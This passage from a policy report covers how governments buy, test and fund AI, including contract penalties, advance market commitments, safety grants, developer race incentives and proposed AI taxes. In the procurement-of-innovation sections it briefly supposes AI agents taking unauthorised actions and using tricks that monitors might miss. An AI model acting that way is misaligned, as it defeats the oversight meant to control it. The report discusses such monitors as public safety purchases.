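Many public buyers don't reach the stage where these statistical problems arise. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied 13 AI purchases and 44 related contracts and agreements at four agencies for *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 19 employees in seven cities. Neither sample is representative, because GAO chose its purchases for variety and the interviewers found cities through personal contacts, which favoured large ones. The interviews also ended in mid-2024, before most of the current federal rules existed.

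The seven cities acquired most of their AI without competitive bidding. Employees used free tools, accepted donations, joined another government's contract or paid with a government purchasing card. In one city, departments could spend up to a five-figure sum with little oversight. The IT department might hear about an AI tool only after staff had started using it and the city had accepted the supplier's terms unchanged. Suppliers also added AI features to software that cities already had, and some refused to let cities opt out.

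Federal agencies can run into similar trouble when they hurry. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used an existing contract to buy a tool that helps communities plan for disasters, because a new contract would have taken too long. It then couldn't require the supplier to test the tool after the award. The Pentagon's Maven programme, which uses AI to look for potential targets in imagery, started without well-defined requirements, so officials couldn't hold suppliers to their weekly deliverables.

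A lack of technical staff can also make it hard to judge bids and performance figures. Officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs struggled to decide how to score competing bids. A privacy specialist in one city asked suppliers for a standard measure of statistical fit, but didn't know whether the figures they sent were good. Other suppliers called basic performance information proprietary. Cities usually couldn't test a system themselves until they had signed a contract.

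Some buyers do better. Maven officials now give several suppliers small contracts and test their products before making a larger commitment. The GSA repeatedly runs the same tests on leading models, partly to see whether new versions justify their higher prices.

But agencies often lose what they learn. FEMA staff noticed that a model for assessing damage from aerial images had trouble telling types of dwellings apart. They told the supplier but kept no record for colleagues elsewhere, and FEMA extended the model's use for another year. GAO found that none of the four agencies required staff to record such lessons. All four agreed to change this.

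### Remedies

The buyers in these two studies mostly responded to problems by refusing to buy, switching a product off or writing a better contract next time. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker. Another city's policy required AI reviews, so an IT director could reject a supplier that wouldn't disclose its model's performance. Reviewers elsewhere often lacked that authority, and many purchases went ahead even though the supplier hadn't met the city's standards.

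Withholding part of the payment gives a supplier a reason to fix smaller failures only if the supplier expects the agency to run the test. Suppose an agency pays $1 million a year and holds back $100,000 until the assistant passes the 299-case test. If the agency always runs the test, an assistant that fails 2 percent of the time will almost certainly not pass, so the supplier should be willing to spend $60,000 on a repair. If the agency runs the test only half of the time, the supplier's expected loss falls to about $50,000, which is less than the price of the repair, so the supplier saves money by not fixing the fault.

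A single mistake in a small test is weak grounds for a penalty, though, since the table shows that good systems often make one. It would be fairer to run a larger test and withhold money only if the system fails that too.

Ending a contract is a stronger threat but can take months, as the Pentagon's 180-day deadline for removing Anthropic's products shows. Debarment, which shuts a supplier out of future federal contracts, would be too harsh for a missed accuracy target.

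Under the False Claims Act, suppliers that knowingly make false claims for payment can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. A developer could be liable for inventing test results, but not for honestly reporting a disappointing score. The falsehood must also matter to the government's decision to pay. The Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that if the government knows about a violation and pays in full anyway, this is strong evidence that the requirement didn't matter. An agency that pays in full despite knowing about failed tests may therefore weaken a later case against the supplier.

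### The cost for small suppliers

Testing costs about the same whether the supplier is large or small. Suppose a person needs two minutes to grade each of 3,000 answers and costs $60 an hour. One round of testing then costs $6,000, and an initial test plus 12 monthly retests costs $78,000. That is about 8 percent of the median state AI contract and more than the value of a $50,000 contract. A small firm that builds its product on another company's model also can't choose when to retest, because the other company decides when to update the model.

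Whether testing is worth the money depends mostly on how many people use the system. If testing halves a 2 percent failure rate for an assistant that serves 100,000 claimants a year, it prevents 1,000 mistakes at a cost of $78 each. The cost rises to $7,800 per mistake prevented if the assistant serves only 1,000 claimants, because the same testing then prevents just ten. Cities that use a purchase's price to decide how closely to examine it are therefore using the wrong measure, since a free chatbot can mislead as many people as an expensive one.

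Agencies could help small suppliers by paying for the tests and sharing the results. The city employees Johnson and colleagues interviewed wanted someone to vet AI systems for them, partly because suppliers reported results on their own private data, which made products hard to compare. In July 2026 NIST launched a programme that tests models on data their developers can't see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Outside experts can contribute questions, so benefits agencies could perhaps pool their questions and have NIST run them on the leading models. Each agency would still have to test the finished product, but a small supplier could start from results it didn't have to pay for.

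## Pay for safer AI that does not yet exist

Contract conditions and tests help an agency choose among products that suppliers already have, but sometimes none of those products is good enough. For example, an agency that wants to stop AI agents from taking unauthorised actions may find that no monitoring tool on the market catches enough of those actions. It can then use procurement of innovation, paying a company to develop a better tool.

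Naudé and Dimitri wanted governments to use this method on advanced AI itself. A public buyer could ask developers to limit a system's autonomy, or to test it in a virtual world first. But in their model, a second prize for a useful result also makes the dominant AGI more likely, so a government has to be careful about which results it pays for.

### Four ways to buy something that isn't on the market

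In the European Union's pre-commercial procurement, several firms compete in stages. They design a solution, build prototypes and then test a small batch in real conditions, and the buyer drops the weakest after each stage. Suppose six firms get $0.5 million each for designs, three get $2 million each for prototypes and two get $4 million each for field tests. The buyer spends $17 million, compared with $39 million if it had funded all six to the end. The firms normally keep their intellectual property, and the buyer can use the results. But the buyer hasn't promised to order the finished product, and needs a new tender to buy it in quantity.

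An innovation partnership, which EU law has allowed since 2014, combines the research and the purchase. A public body may use one only if nothing on the market meets its need. It agrees performance levels and maximum costs with one or more partners, and can end the partnership after any stage. If the product meets those terms, the public body can buy it without a second tender. This gives firms a stronger reason to invest, but it could tie the buyer to one supplier in a field where the best product changes every few months.

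Naudé and Dimitri recommended both procedures as ways to coordinate the search for AGI and avoid too much competition. Pre-commercial procurement seems poorly suited to this because it pays for more competitors.

A prize pays whoever achieves a result, however they do it. In an advance market commitment, a buyer promises to buy a product that nobody sells yet if it meets technical specifications agreed beforehand. *A decisive shift to power British AI*, a 2026 UK government announcement, describes such a promise as binding.

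| Method | Who pays if the product fails | When it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| **Pre-commercial procurement** | Mostly the buyer | Nobody knows which approach will work |
| **Innovation partnership** | Mostly the buyer, up to the stage at which it stops | The buyer needs the product and will use it for years |
| **Prize** | The competitors | One demonstration is enough |
| **Advance market commitment** | The firms | The buyer can describe the finished product and needs a steady supply |

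### When a firm accepts an advance market commitment

A firm without rivals takes part if its expected earnings at least cover the cost of development:

s × (p − m) × Q ≥ D

Here s is the chance of success, p is the promised price, m is the cost of supplying one unit, Q is the promised quantity, and D is the development cost.

Suppose a government promises to buy 1,000 licences for an agent-monitoring tool at $50,000 each. Serving each licence costs $10,000, so a successful firm earns $40 million before development costs. If development costs $12 million, the firm needs at least a 30 percent chance of success to break even. With a 40 percent chance, it can expect to earn $16 million, which is $4 million more than development costs, so it takes part.

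Other firms may do the same calculation. If each has an independent 40 percent chance and the successful ones share the order equally, the promise attracts two:

| Firms taking part | Each firm's expected earnings before development costs | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | $16.0 million | 40% |
| **2** | $12.8 million | 64% |
| **3** | $10.5 million | 78% |

A price of about $56,000 would bring in the third firm. The government's expected bill would rise from $32 million to about $44 million, but the government would still pay nothing if all three firms failed.

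Firms also have to believe the promise. If the lone firm sees a one-in-four chance that a later government will cancel the order, its expected $16 million falls to $12 million and it only breaks even. A second firm would stay away. The public order can be smaller if a firm also expects to sell the tool to private customers such as banks.

### The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

The best-known advance market commitment paid for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. Five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion, and the programme began in 2009. Manufacturers had to supply poor countries for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose, and also received a share of the fund. A company that promised 30 million doses a year, 15 percent of the target, got 15 percent of the fund, or $225 million. This payment raised its average price over the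 ten years to about $4.25 a dose.

*Advance Market Commitments* (Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder, 2020) reports that manufacturers developed three vaccines and that the programme reached more than 150 million children, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. Critics dispute how much of the vaccines' benefit the programme caused. Pfizer and GSK had almost finished their vaccines, which they also meant to sell in rich countries, before the programme began. Donald Light, a health policy scholar, argued that the donors were largely paying extra for products that companies had already developed.

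Kremer, who had helped develop the idea of such commitments, and his co-authors accept that the vaccines were close to completion. They think the main benefit was production capacity for poor countries that companies might not otherwise have built. They compare the pneumococcal vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine, which became available at about the same time without a commitment. In poor countries, coverage of the pneumococcal vaccine caught up with the worldwide rate almost five years sooner. But the two vaccines came from different factories with different supply problems, so the comparison is only suggestive.

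The programme is more likely to have influenced research on the third vaccine, from the Serum Institute of India. That vaccine arrived a decade after the programme began and cost $2 a dose, although its developers also had research grants.

AI safety would be harder to buy this way. What counts as protection against pneumococcus changes little in ten years, but a monitor that catches the tricks of today's AI agents might miss next year's. A promise to buy AI safety tools would need a specification that an independent body could update, and firms would want some assurance that the body wouldn't change the requirements just as they met them.

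### What research contracts and prizes achieve

Causal evidence on the EU procedures is scarce, and the strongest studies of research awards come from US programmes for small firms. In *Financing Innovation*, Sabrina Howell (2017) compared applicants ranked just above and just below the cutoff for an Energy Department award. A first award of $150,000 raised a firm's chance of later getting venture capital from 10 to 19 percent and increased patents and revenue. The money seems to have helped by paying for prototypes. Second-stage awards of about $1 million had much smaller effects.

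In *Opening up Military Innovation*, Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2021) studied an Air Force programme that ran two kinds of competition at the same time. In one, firms could propose their own ideas, and winning an award led to more commercial innovation and more military use of the technology. In the other, the Air Force specified what it wanted, and winning had no such benefits, though winners went on to win more awards from the same programme.

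This counts somewhat against advance market commitments for AI safety, because the buyer has to specify the product. A government could start with small research contracts on ideas that firms propose, then promise a larger purchase once it knows what a good tool looks like.

Prizes can encourage innovation without much money. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2012) examined a century of competitions held by the Royal Agricultural Society of England. The prizes attracted more entrants and improved the quality of patents, and medals mattered more than cash.

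Public research money also tends to attract private money. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen used changes in defence budgets to estimate this effect in rich countries. When a government increased its research funding for an industry by 10 percent, companies increased their own research spending by roughly 5 percent. A government that funds work close to the AI frontier would therefore probably speed it up by more than its own budget suggests.

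### Britain's promise to buy AI chips

The UK has applied the vaccine idea to AI chips. In November 2025 its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, offered to spend up to £100 million on chips for public supercomputers once companies reached a performance benchmark (*New Measures Harnessing AI to Deliver National Renewal*, 2025). In June 2026 the science and technology department, DSIT, raised the sum to £150 million and planned a further £250 million for specialised chips (*UK AI Hardware Plan*, 2026). The chips are for inference (running a finished model) and must outperform the best existing hardware.

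DSIT had planned to award the contracts in the summer. In December the government awarded contracts worth £146.8 million to three British companies, Fractile, OLIX and Lumai, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million in further support* (2026). In its *Expression of interest AIRR heterogeneous supercomputer host site selection*, DSIT expects the first of the hardware to go live in early 2028.

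The commitment's effect is as hard to isolate as that of the vaccine programme. Fractile raised £165 million from investors in May, and OLIX raised about £232 million in August, according to UKTN's *UK chip firm OLIX valued at more than £2bn after major investment* (2026). Together they had raised more than two and a half times the value of all three contracts before the government awarded any of them. They might have built the chips without the commitment, or investors may have invested partly because they thought a government order was likely.

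The government has also invested in both companies through its Sovereign AI fund. If payment still depends on a benchmark, officials will have to decide whether companies in which the government has a stake have passed it. An outside tester would make that decision easier to trust.

None of this is mainly a safety measure, and it could slightly speed up the race. DSIT wants to expand a test laboratory that would demonstrate new hardware to customers, including frontier AI labs. If cheaper chips cut research costs by a fifth, the leading team in Naudé and Dimitri's main example would invest 8 units instead of 6. The hardware plan does include £18 million for hardware security research, about an eighth of the value of the chip contracts.

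### Public money for AI safety

The Alignment Project is the UK's largest joint fund for alignment, the work of making AI reliably do what people intend. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, opened it in July 2025 with £15 million (AISI, *The Alignment Project*). By February 2026 it had £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and had awarded its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries (*OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*). Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business also support it.

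The grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and AISI can add computing access and help from its own researchers. A grant pays for research whether or not the method works, which suits a field where nobody can yet write the specification for an advance market commitment. Money from developers makes the fund larger, but depending on it might make the fund's managers reluctant to support work that strengthens the case for slowing those developers down. Having a public body run the fund only partly solves this problem.

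A second British scheme buys research from small AI companies. It had £100 million at launch and £180 million by December 2026. Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* lists four initial challenges. One is to find ways to assess or reduce the risks of AI agents, with a preference for solutions that can spread widely, such as open-source ones.

The Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026) reports that the first two contracts went to other challenges. Arondite gets £3.1 million to let the armed forces swap AI models without replacing the systems underneath. Doubleword gets £2 million to run open-weight models for the government over 18 months, and aims to halve the cost of each unit of AI output. Neither product is a safety tool, though Arondite's would make it easier for the military to drop a supplier that ignored its conditions.

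The UK also pays for safety work that many buyers could share. DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026) is a contract for a centre that will speed up the development of new AI testing tools. The *Funded projects* of ARIA, a public agency for high-risk research, include work on formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that software meets its specification.

A US prize has produced more measurable results. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, asked teams to build AI systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software. In the 2025 final of its AI Cyber Challenge, the seven teams' systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. The winning team received $4 million, and all the finalists agreed to make their systems open source so that any software maintainer could use them.

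### How to pay without speeding up the race

The way a government pays can matter more than the amount. In the two-developer example, a larger prize for the winner makes hurrying more attractive. Suppose the government instead pays 20 to each developer that goes slowly, whoever wins. A can then expect 65 from going slowly and 64 from hurrying if its rival goes slowly, or 36 from going slowly and 35 from hurrying if its rival hurries. Both developers therefore go slowly, as they would if the government charged them 20 for hurrying, but the government has to pay both of them.

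Paying for safer AI at the frontier would be extremely expensive, because even a short delay can cost a leading developer hundreds of millions of dollars. It is much cheaper to pay for tools that give no developer a lead in capability, such as tests, monitors and access controls.

Choosing those tools takes some care because many skills are useful for both attack and defence. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers researchers up to $50,000 in computing credits. It suggests, as a hypothesis for them to test, that sorting, detecting and guarding against threats may help defenders more, while exploiting flaws and evading detection help attackers. DARPA's prize handled this sensibly by rewarding repairs as well as discoveries.

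Safety research can also turn into a capability. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI on human judgements, partly because they wanted systems to follow goals that are hard to write down. The same approach later helped turn language models into ChatGPT, which intensified the race. No buyer could reliably predict a case like that, but several contract terms would limit the damage:

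- The supplier must publish the tool or license it to every developer on the same terms.
- Every firm that meets the standard by the deadline gets paid, with no bonus for being first.
- Entrants must make an existing model safer, so training a more powerful one doesn't help them win.

The British scheme for small companies lets suppliers keep their intellectual property, which encourages them to take part. But a frontier lab could then buy a successful supplier and keep its tool from rivals. A public right to license the tool to others would prevent this but would probably raise the price.

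Another approach is to make developers compete on safety. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) proposes a scheme in which a regulator bars any model that falls below a minimum safety score, pairs the remaining models at random, and pays a premium to the safer one in each pair. Because a developer doesn't know how much its rival has spent on safety, it has a reason to exceed the minimum. In the paper's experiments, safety scores were 20 percent higher and participation 15 percent higher than with a minimum standard alone.

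The scheme assumes that a regulator can reduce safety to one score and that more spending always raises it. The premium also has to be large enough to influence developers. Bornstein and colleagues give the examples of a $10,000 tax credit and a model worth $3 billion to Google, but a credit that small would hardly influence Google. They also suggest faster permission to release a model. That would be worth far more to a developer in a race and would let developers get ahead by making their models safer, but it would also bring powerful models into use sooner.

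Since safer AI also makes hurrying more attractive, paying for safety works best alongside a common rule on speed.

### A government-led coalition that builds AI itself

Naudé and Dimitri take public buying further by proposing that a coalition of governments, such as the EU, drive the development of AGI instead of leaving it to private companies. They accept that this amounts to nationalising AGI, and suggest combining it with a high tax on unfriendly AGI. They treat AGI as a public good that needs only one successful effort, after which every country can benefit.

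A single project with no rivals could wait until its system was safe. Elected governments would control it, at least in principle, and no company could keep all the profits. But these advantages depend on the coalition replacing the private developers rather than becoming one more competitor. Public institutions can build AI models, as Swiss universities did with the open model Apertus in 2025, but that model was well behind the frontier.

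The coalition would also hold a great deal of power. AGI is a public good only if its owner shares it, and the officials in charge might prefer to use it against rivals abroad or opponents at home. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Rose Hadshar and colleagues, 2024) argues against merging Western efforts, mainly because a merger would concentrate power. With several developers, each can at least check what the others are doing.

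A merger could also replace a race between companies with one between states. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when no team knows anyone's capability, the risk depends on the number of teams multiplied by their enmity. If μ is 1, five companies with an enmity of 0.3 run a 33 percent risk of disaster, while two state projects with an enmity of 1 run a 50 percent risk. Merging the five companies into those two state projects makes the race safer only if the companies' enmity was above 0.4. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that rivals might respond to a US crash programme with sabotage, which the model leaves out.

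A coalition that included both the United States and China would avoid this second race, but each country would worry that the other was learning from the joint project while running a secret one. They could start by jointly paying for safety tests and monitoring tools, since neither would lose much if the other left with the results.

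## Choose what to tax

A government that wants to pay for AI safety tests could raise the money by taxing AI companies. The choice of what to tax would largely determine whether the tax also slows the race between developers. In *34 Ways to Tax AI*, Ramzanali (2026) lists taxes on data centres, chips, data, AI companies and their products, and automation, along with general taxes on business and wealth, but doesn't recommend any one of them.

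A tax's effect on the race depends most on whether it falls on research or on serving customers, because developers can often use the same chips for either.

| Tax base | Who pays | What the government must measure | What the tax discourages | Where it falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Profits and windfall gains** | Profitable companies | Income minus allowed costs | Fairly little | On whatever earns a profit, mostly customers |
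| **Company shares** | The company's owners | The number of shares | Investing in large AI companies | Both |
| **Revenue** | AI companies or data centre operators | Sales, including those within a corporate group | Selling AI services | Customers, and research on rented computers if data centres pay |
| **Tokens** | AI companies | Tokens and their value | Heavy use of models | Customers, unless internal use counts |
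| **Chips and compute** | Chip buyers or data centre operators | Chips sold or hours run | Buying or running chips | Both |
| **Electricity** | Data centre operators | Metered power | Inefficient computing | Both |
| **Automation** | Employers | Jobs that machines replaced | Replacing workers | Customers |

### Taxing use and taxing computing

A token tax is a charge on the tokens (words, parts of words or other small units of data) that a model processes for its users. Suppose one more hour of chip time is worth $5 to a developer, whether the developer uses it to serve customers or to do research. A 10 percent token tax cuts the value of serving customers to $4.50 and leaves research at $5, so the developer has a reason to move chips into research. A charge of 50 cents on every hour of chip time lowers both values to $4.50, which gives the developer no reason to move chips but some reason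 to run fewer of them.

The token tax also leaves the developer with less money. A company that pays for research out of sales might have to cut that research. But the leading labs also raise money from investors, who may care more about the next model than about this year's sales.

AI research now uses a lot of tokens, because AI agents do part of the work and models generate large amounts of text while they learn by trial and error. A token tax that covered internal use would therefore fall on some of the research that developers are racing to do. It could also make safety work more expensive, since a second model that monitors an AI agent has to read what the agent writes.

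People often use "compute tax" for both kinds of charge. The Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer*, for instance, says a tax on computing resources would likely be based on tokens. A government that wanted to slow research could easily pass a token-based tax by mistake, and it would fall mostly on customers.

### Profits and windfall gains

A profit tax relies on figures that companies already report, and the United States already taxes corporate profits at 21 percent. But Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI aren't profitable, so they pay no federal corporate income tax. The big companies that sell computing or distribute AI are profitable but pay far less than 21 percent. Ramzanali cites effective rates of 7.9 percent for Alphabet, 3.6 percent for Meta, 2.4 percent for Microsoft and 1.4 percent for Amazon.

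A windfall tax applies only to profit above some normal level. It would raise almost nothing from AI labs today but could raise a great deal from a lab that won the race. Faivre and Cen regard such taxes mainly as a way to share gains, because the taxes don't single out harmful activity. A company can usually deduct research costs from its profit, whether the research is careful or rushed.

Senator Mark Kelly has proposed that the AI industry pay for a fund for workers and infrastructure. The Tax Foundation, a think tank that generally favours lower taxes, notes that Kelly suggests taxing profits or revenue but doesn't specify a mechanism.

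### Company shares

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June 2026, would collect a tax in shares. A company with more than $200 million a year in AI revenue would have to issue enough new shares to give the government half of the total. If it had 100 million shares, it would issue another 100 million to the government, leaving its existing owners with half of the company. Whenever it issued more shares, even to pay employees, it would have to issue the same number to the government.

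The bill covers companies that develop, distribute or sell a model that took at least 10²⁵ computing operations to train. It also covers AI data centres, the chips inside them and advanced robotics. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) lists this breadth among the plan's practical problems. A company with other lines of business would have to split off its AI business, and the government would take half of the AI business and none of the rest.

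A share tax works even if a company makes no profit, but it doesn't immediately produce cash. Sanders wants the fund to pay out 5 percent of its value each year without selling shares. A fund holding $500 billion of shares in companies that paid no dividends would need to find $25 billion a year somewhere else.

The voting rights matter more for the race. A seven-person commission would vote the government's shares and appoint directors, who could put public safety ahead of profit. Because the fund would own half of every large lab, it would gain little if one lab beat another and would lose if an accident ruined them all. That would give it a good reason to slow all of them down. But the bill forbids the commission to vote in ways that coordinate competing companies, so it could press each lab separately to be careful but couldn't arrange a common rule.

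Some developers like the general idea. The bill quotes OpenAI's proposal for a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, and Anthropic's proposal for a sovereign wealth fund that would also "shape the sector's behavior". *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Sanders in June and agreed that the public should have a stake. Neither company told Osmonbekov whether it supports the public-ownership plans now in Congress.

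### Revenue

Amodei has suggested a 3 percent federal tax on revenue from the use of AI models. He called it a "reasonable solution to the problem" of job losses, although it isn't in Anthropic's interest. At its sales pace in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic would owe about $2 billion a year. Revenue is harder than profit to reduce with clever accounting. But the tax wouldn't fall directly on research, which earns no revenue until a developer sells the result.

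Senator Ron Wyden would instead tax data centre operators. In August 2026, his staff on the Senate Finance Committee (2026) proposed a tax of a low single-digit percentage on the gross receipts of US data centre operators, meaning their sales before subtracting any costs. When a lab rents a data centre for research, the rent is part of the operator's receipts, so this tax does reach research. But a lab that owns its data centres pays itself no rent. Unless the final bill assigned a value to internal use, the tax would favour Google, which owns many data centres, over labs that rent most of their computing.

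Michel (2026), in *Senator Wyden's AI Tax Could Push Data Center Tax Rates Above 100 Percent*, objects that a tax on receipts does not depend on whether a business makes money. At a rate of 3 percent, a data centre with $100 million in receipts and $2 million in profit would owe $3 million. One with the same receipts and $40 million in profit would also owe $3 million, only 7.5 percent of its profit.

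### Tokens

The best-known token tax is proposed in the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, which Representatives Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs introduced in the U.S. House on 6 August 2026. A large AI company would owe 2 percent of the value of its tokens or 3 percent of its revenue from AI services, whichever is higher. These rates would apply while unemployment is 5 percent or less and increase if it goes higher. Some of their allies in the Senate, including Sanders, have separate AI tax bills.

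If a company sells all its tokens at the market price, 3 percent of its revenue is more than 2 percent of the tokens' value, so the "token tax" is in effect a revenue tax. The token calculation matters only if the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the taxable revenue, which could happen if a company gave away many tokens or used them itself.

The Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) describes a tax on tokens that companies sell. PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary on a website that tracks legislation, describes a tax on all tokens that companies process, with exclusions for some research and nonprofit uses. On that broader reading, a lab with $60 billion in taxable sales would owe more under the token calculation once it had used or given away tokens worth over $30 billion. But if the exclusions cover a lab's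 own research, the bill would do little to discourage that research.

Casar's bill has a special rule for open-weight models, which have no seller to tax once people have downloaded them. The company that deploys the model pays the tax if it uses the model to reduce its workforce costs.

Companies already count tokens to bill their customers, but a token isn't a standard unit like a litre. Different models divide the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, so a fixed charge per token would reward developers for making tokens larger. Taxing the value of tokens avoids this, but someone then has to estimate the value of the tokens a free search engine processes. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026), the economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin asks how a tax office would identify a single token.

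Bill Gates has also called for taxing tokens and robots. Gabriel Weinberg, who founded the search company DuckDuckGo, has said the company would accept a 10 percent tax on its token use.

### Chips and compute

A few companies make nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, so a government can tax chip sales without tracking every user. But a tax at purchase stops influencing a company once the company has paid. It also doesn't apply to chips that companies already own, which helps the developers with the largest stocks. A charge on computing time avoids both problems but requires records from every data centre.

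Neither charge separates research from customer service, since a government would need to know what each chip was doing to tell them apart. Faivre and Cen warn that taxing all training would also affect the many smaller companies that adapt an existing model to their own field. Those companies might use the unadapted model instead, which could make their products worse. A government could avoid this by exempting training below a certain size.

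The US government already charges for some chip sales, but not to slow its own developers. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chips sold to China. The legality of that arrangement is uncertain because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. In January 2026 President Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on imports of some advanced chips, with an exemption for chips that go into US data centres. In practice the tariff applies mainly to chips that pass through the United States on their way to China. It makes research more expensive for Chinese developers but does not affect the race between American labs.

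### Data-centre electricity

Virginia has what appears to be the first US tax on data centres' electricity. The Virginia General Assembly's *Data center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026) charges data centres 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour from July 2026 until the end of June 2028. It applies to facilities equipped for at least one megawatt of power and also covers electricity they generate themselves. The rate is the same for AI as for other computing, such as storing bank records.

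The tax is small compared with the cost of AI. Suppose a chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its cooling, and rents for $2 an hour. The tax would be 1.65 cents an hour, or 0.8 percent of the rent. The Uptime Institute, which advises data centre operators, calculates that reducing a facility's load by one megawatt saves about $96,000 a year in tax before refunds. This saving rewards efficiency, but a developer can instead use more efficient chips to do more research with the same power.

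The refunds weaken the tax further. The Virginia General Assembly expected the tax to raise $600 million a year, and the state may keep no more than that. Any excess goes back to data centres in proportion to what they paid. Collections reach the limit at about 54.5 billion kilowatt-hours a year. If the industry used twice as much, it would still pay $600 million in total, and the rate after refunds would fall to 0.55 cents per kilowatt-hour. An individual company would still pay more if it used more power.

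Two proposals would extend the idea to the whole country. One is a bill introduced by Representative Andrea Salinas for a federal tax of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour on data centres with more than one megawatt of capacity. Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that Salinas expects the tax to raise $1.76 billion a year.

In *Warren for TIME* (Office of Sen. Elizabeth Warren, 2026), Warren calls for a tax on the energy data centres use, with larger ones paying more, but doesn't give a rate. She would also tax large fortunes and raise taxes on corporations and capital gains. She doesn't want to slow development, and promises that America would remain "competitive in the AI race".

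Utilities can also protect households without a tax. Faivre and Cen describe a rule in Ohio that makes large data centres pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. This discourages companies from reserving power for data centres they may never build. Sweden and Norway have instead ended a reduced electricity tax rate for data centres.

### Automation

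An automation tax makes employers pay when they replace workers with machines. Ramzanali's list includes taxes on robots and layoffs, a surcharge for displaced workers, and equal tax treatment of labour and capital. About three-quarters of federal revenue comes from taxes on labour, a figure Ramzanali takes from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood. The main fiscal worry is that this revenue would shrink if AI did more of the work, even as the economy grew.

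Deciding which jobs a machine replaced is difficult. A law firm that dismisses ten assistants might owe a layoff tax, but a firm that never hires any would not. South Korea's policy, often called the first robot tax, avoided this problem by reducing a tax break for automation equipment.

These taxes discourage employers from using AI to replace people, so they affect developers mostly through lower sales. That leaves a serious gap for a government worried about a race, because a lab that automated its own research would probably owe little unless it also dismissed researchers.

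### Where the money would go

The stated purposes of these measures are mostly revenue, jobs and energy costs:

| Measure | Main use of the money | Status |
|---|---|---|
| **Virginia's electricity tax** | The state's general budget | In force since July 2026 |
| **Casar's token and revenue tax** | Public job creation | In House committees since August 2026 |
| **Sanders's share tax** | Payments to Americans and public services | In the Senate Finance Committee since June 2026 |
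| **Salinas's electricity tax** | Public lands, housing, waste clean-up and infrastructure | Introduced in August 2026 |
| **Wyden's data centre tax** | Workers and communities | Draft proposal from August 2026 |
| **Warren's energy tax** | Health care, education and jobs | Outlined in May 2026 |

None of them has slower AI development as a stated aim. Sanders's bill comes closest, because the government's directors would have to consider public safety.

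AI oversight isn't a main use of the money either, although Faivre and Cen consider it one of the best reasons for an AI tax. Congress gave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests advanced models, at most $10 million for 2026. A 3 percent revenue tax on Anthropic alone would raise about 200 times as much. But lawmakers would have to reserve the money for oversight, because otherwise they could spend it on anything in the next budget.

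All the sponsors are Democrats except Sanders, an independent who votes with them, but the Republican senator Josh Hawley calls the push to tax AI companies "not bad" in CPA Practice Advisor's *Artificial Intelligence Becomes Ripe Target for Taxes*. Faivre and Cen point out that the Senate can pass tax measures with a simple majority through a special budget process, while most other laws on AI would need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster.

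### Tax breaks for building data centres

Virginia still gives data centres far more in tax breaks than it expects to collect from its new electricity tax. Exempting their equipment from sales tax cost the state about $1.6 billion in the last fiscal year, according to Kiplinger's *Virginia Approves First-of-Its-Kind Data Center Power Consumption Tax* (2026). Some state senators wanted to end the exemption, but the governor and members of the other chamber worried that changing it before its planned end in 2035 would make Virginia look unreliable to investors. The two sides compromised on the electricity tax.

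Suppose an AI chip and its share of a server cost $40,000. At the 6 percent sales tax rate in Northern Virginia, the exemption saves the buyer $2,400. If the chip draws 1.5 kilowatts around the clock, the electricity tax comes to about $720 over five years. Together, the two policies therefore make installing the chip cheaper than it would be with neither.

The main federal break is 100 percent bonus depreciation, which lets a company deduct the full cost of equipment in the year it buys it, a practice called expensing. On $1 billion of servers, a profitable company saves $210 million in tax immediately. Spreading the deduction evenly over five years would save the same amount more slowly, and at an interest rate of 8 percent, the delay would cost the company about $29 million, or 3 percent of the price of the servers. Labs that make losses can't use the deduction yet, but they may benefit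 through lower rents if their cloud provider can.

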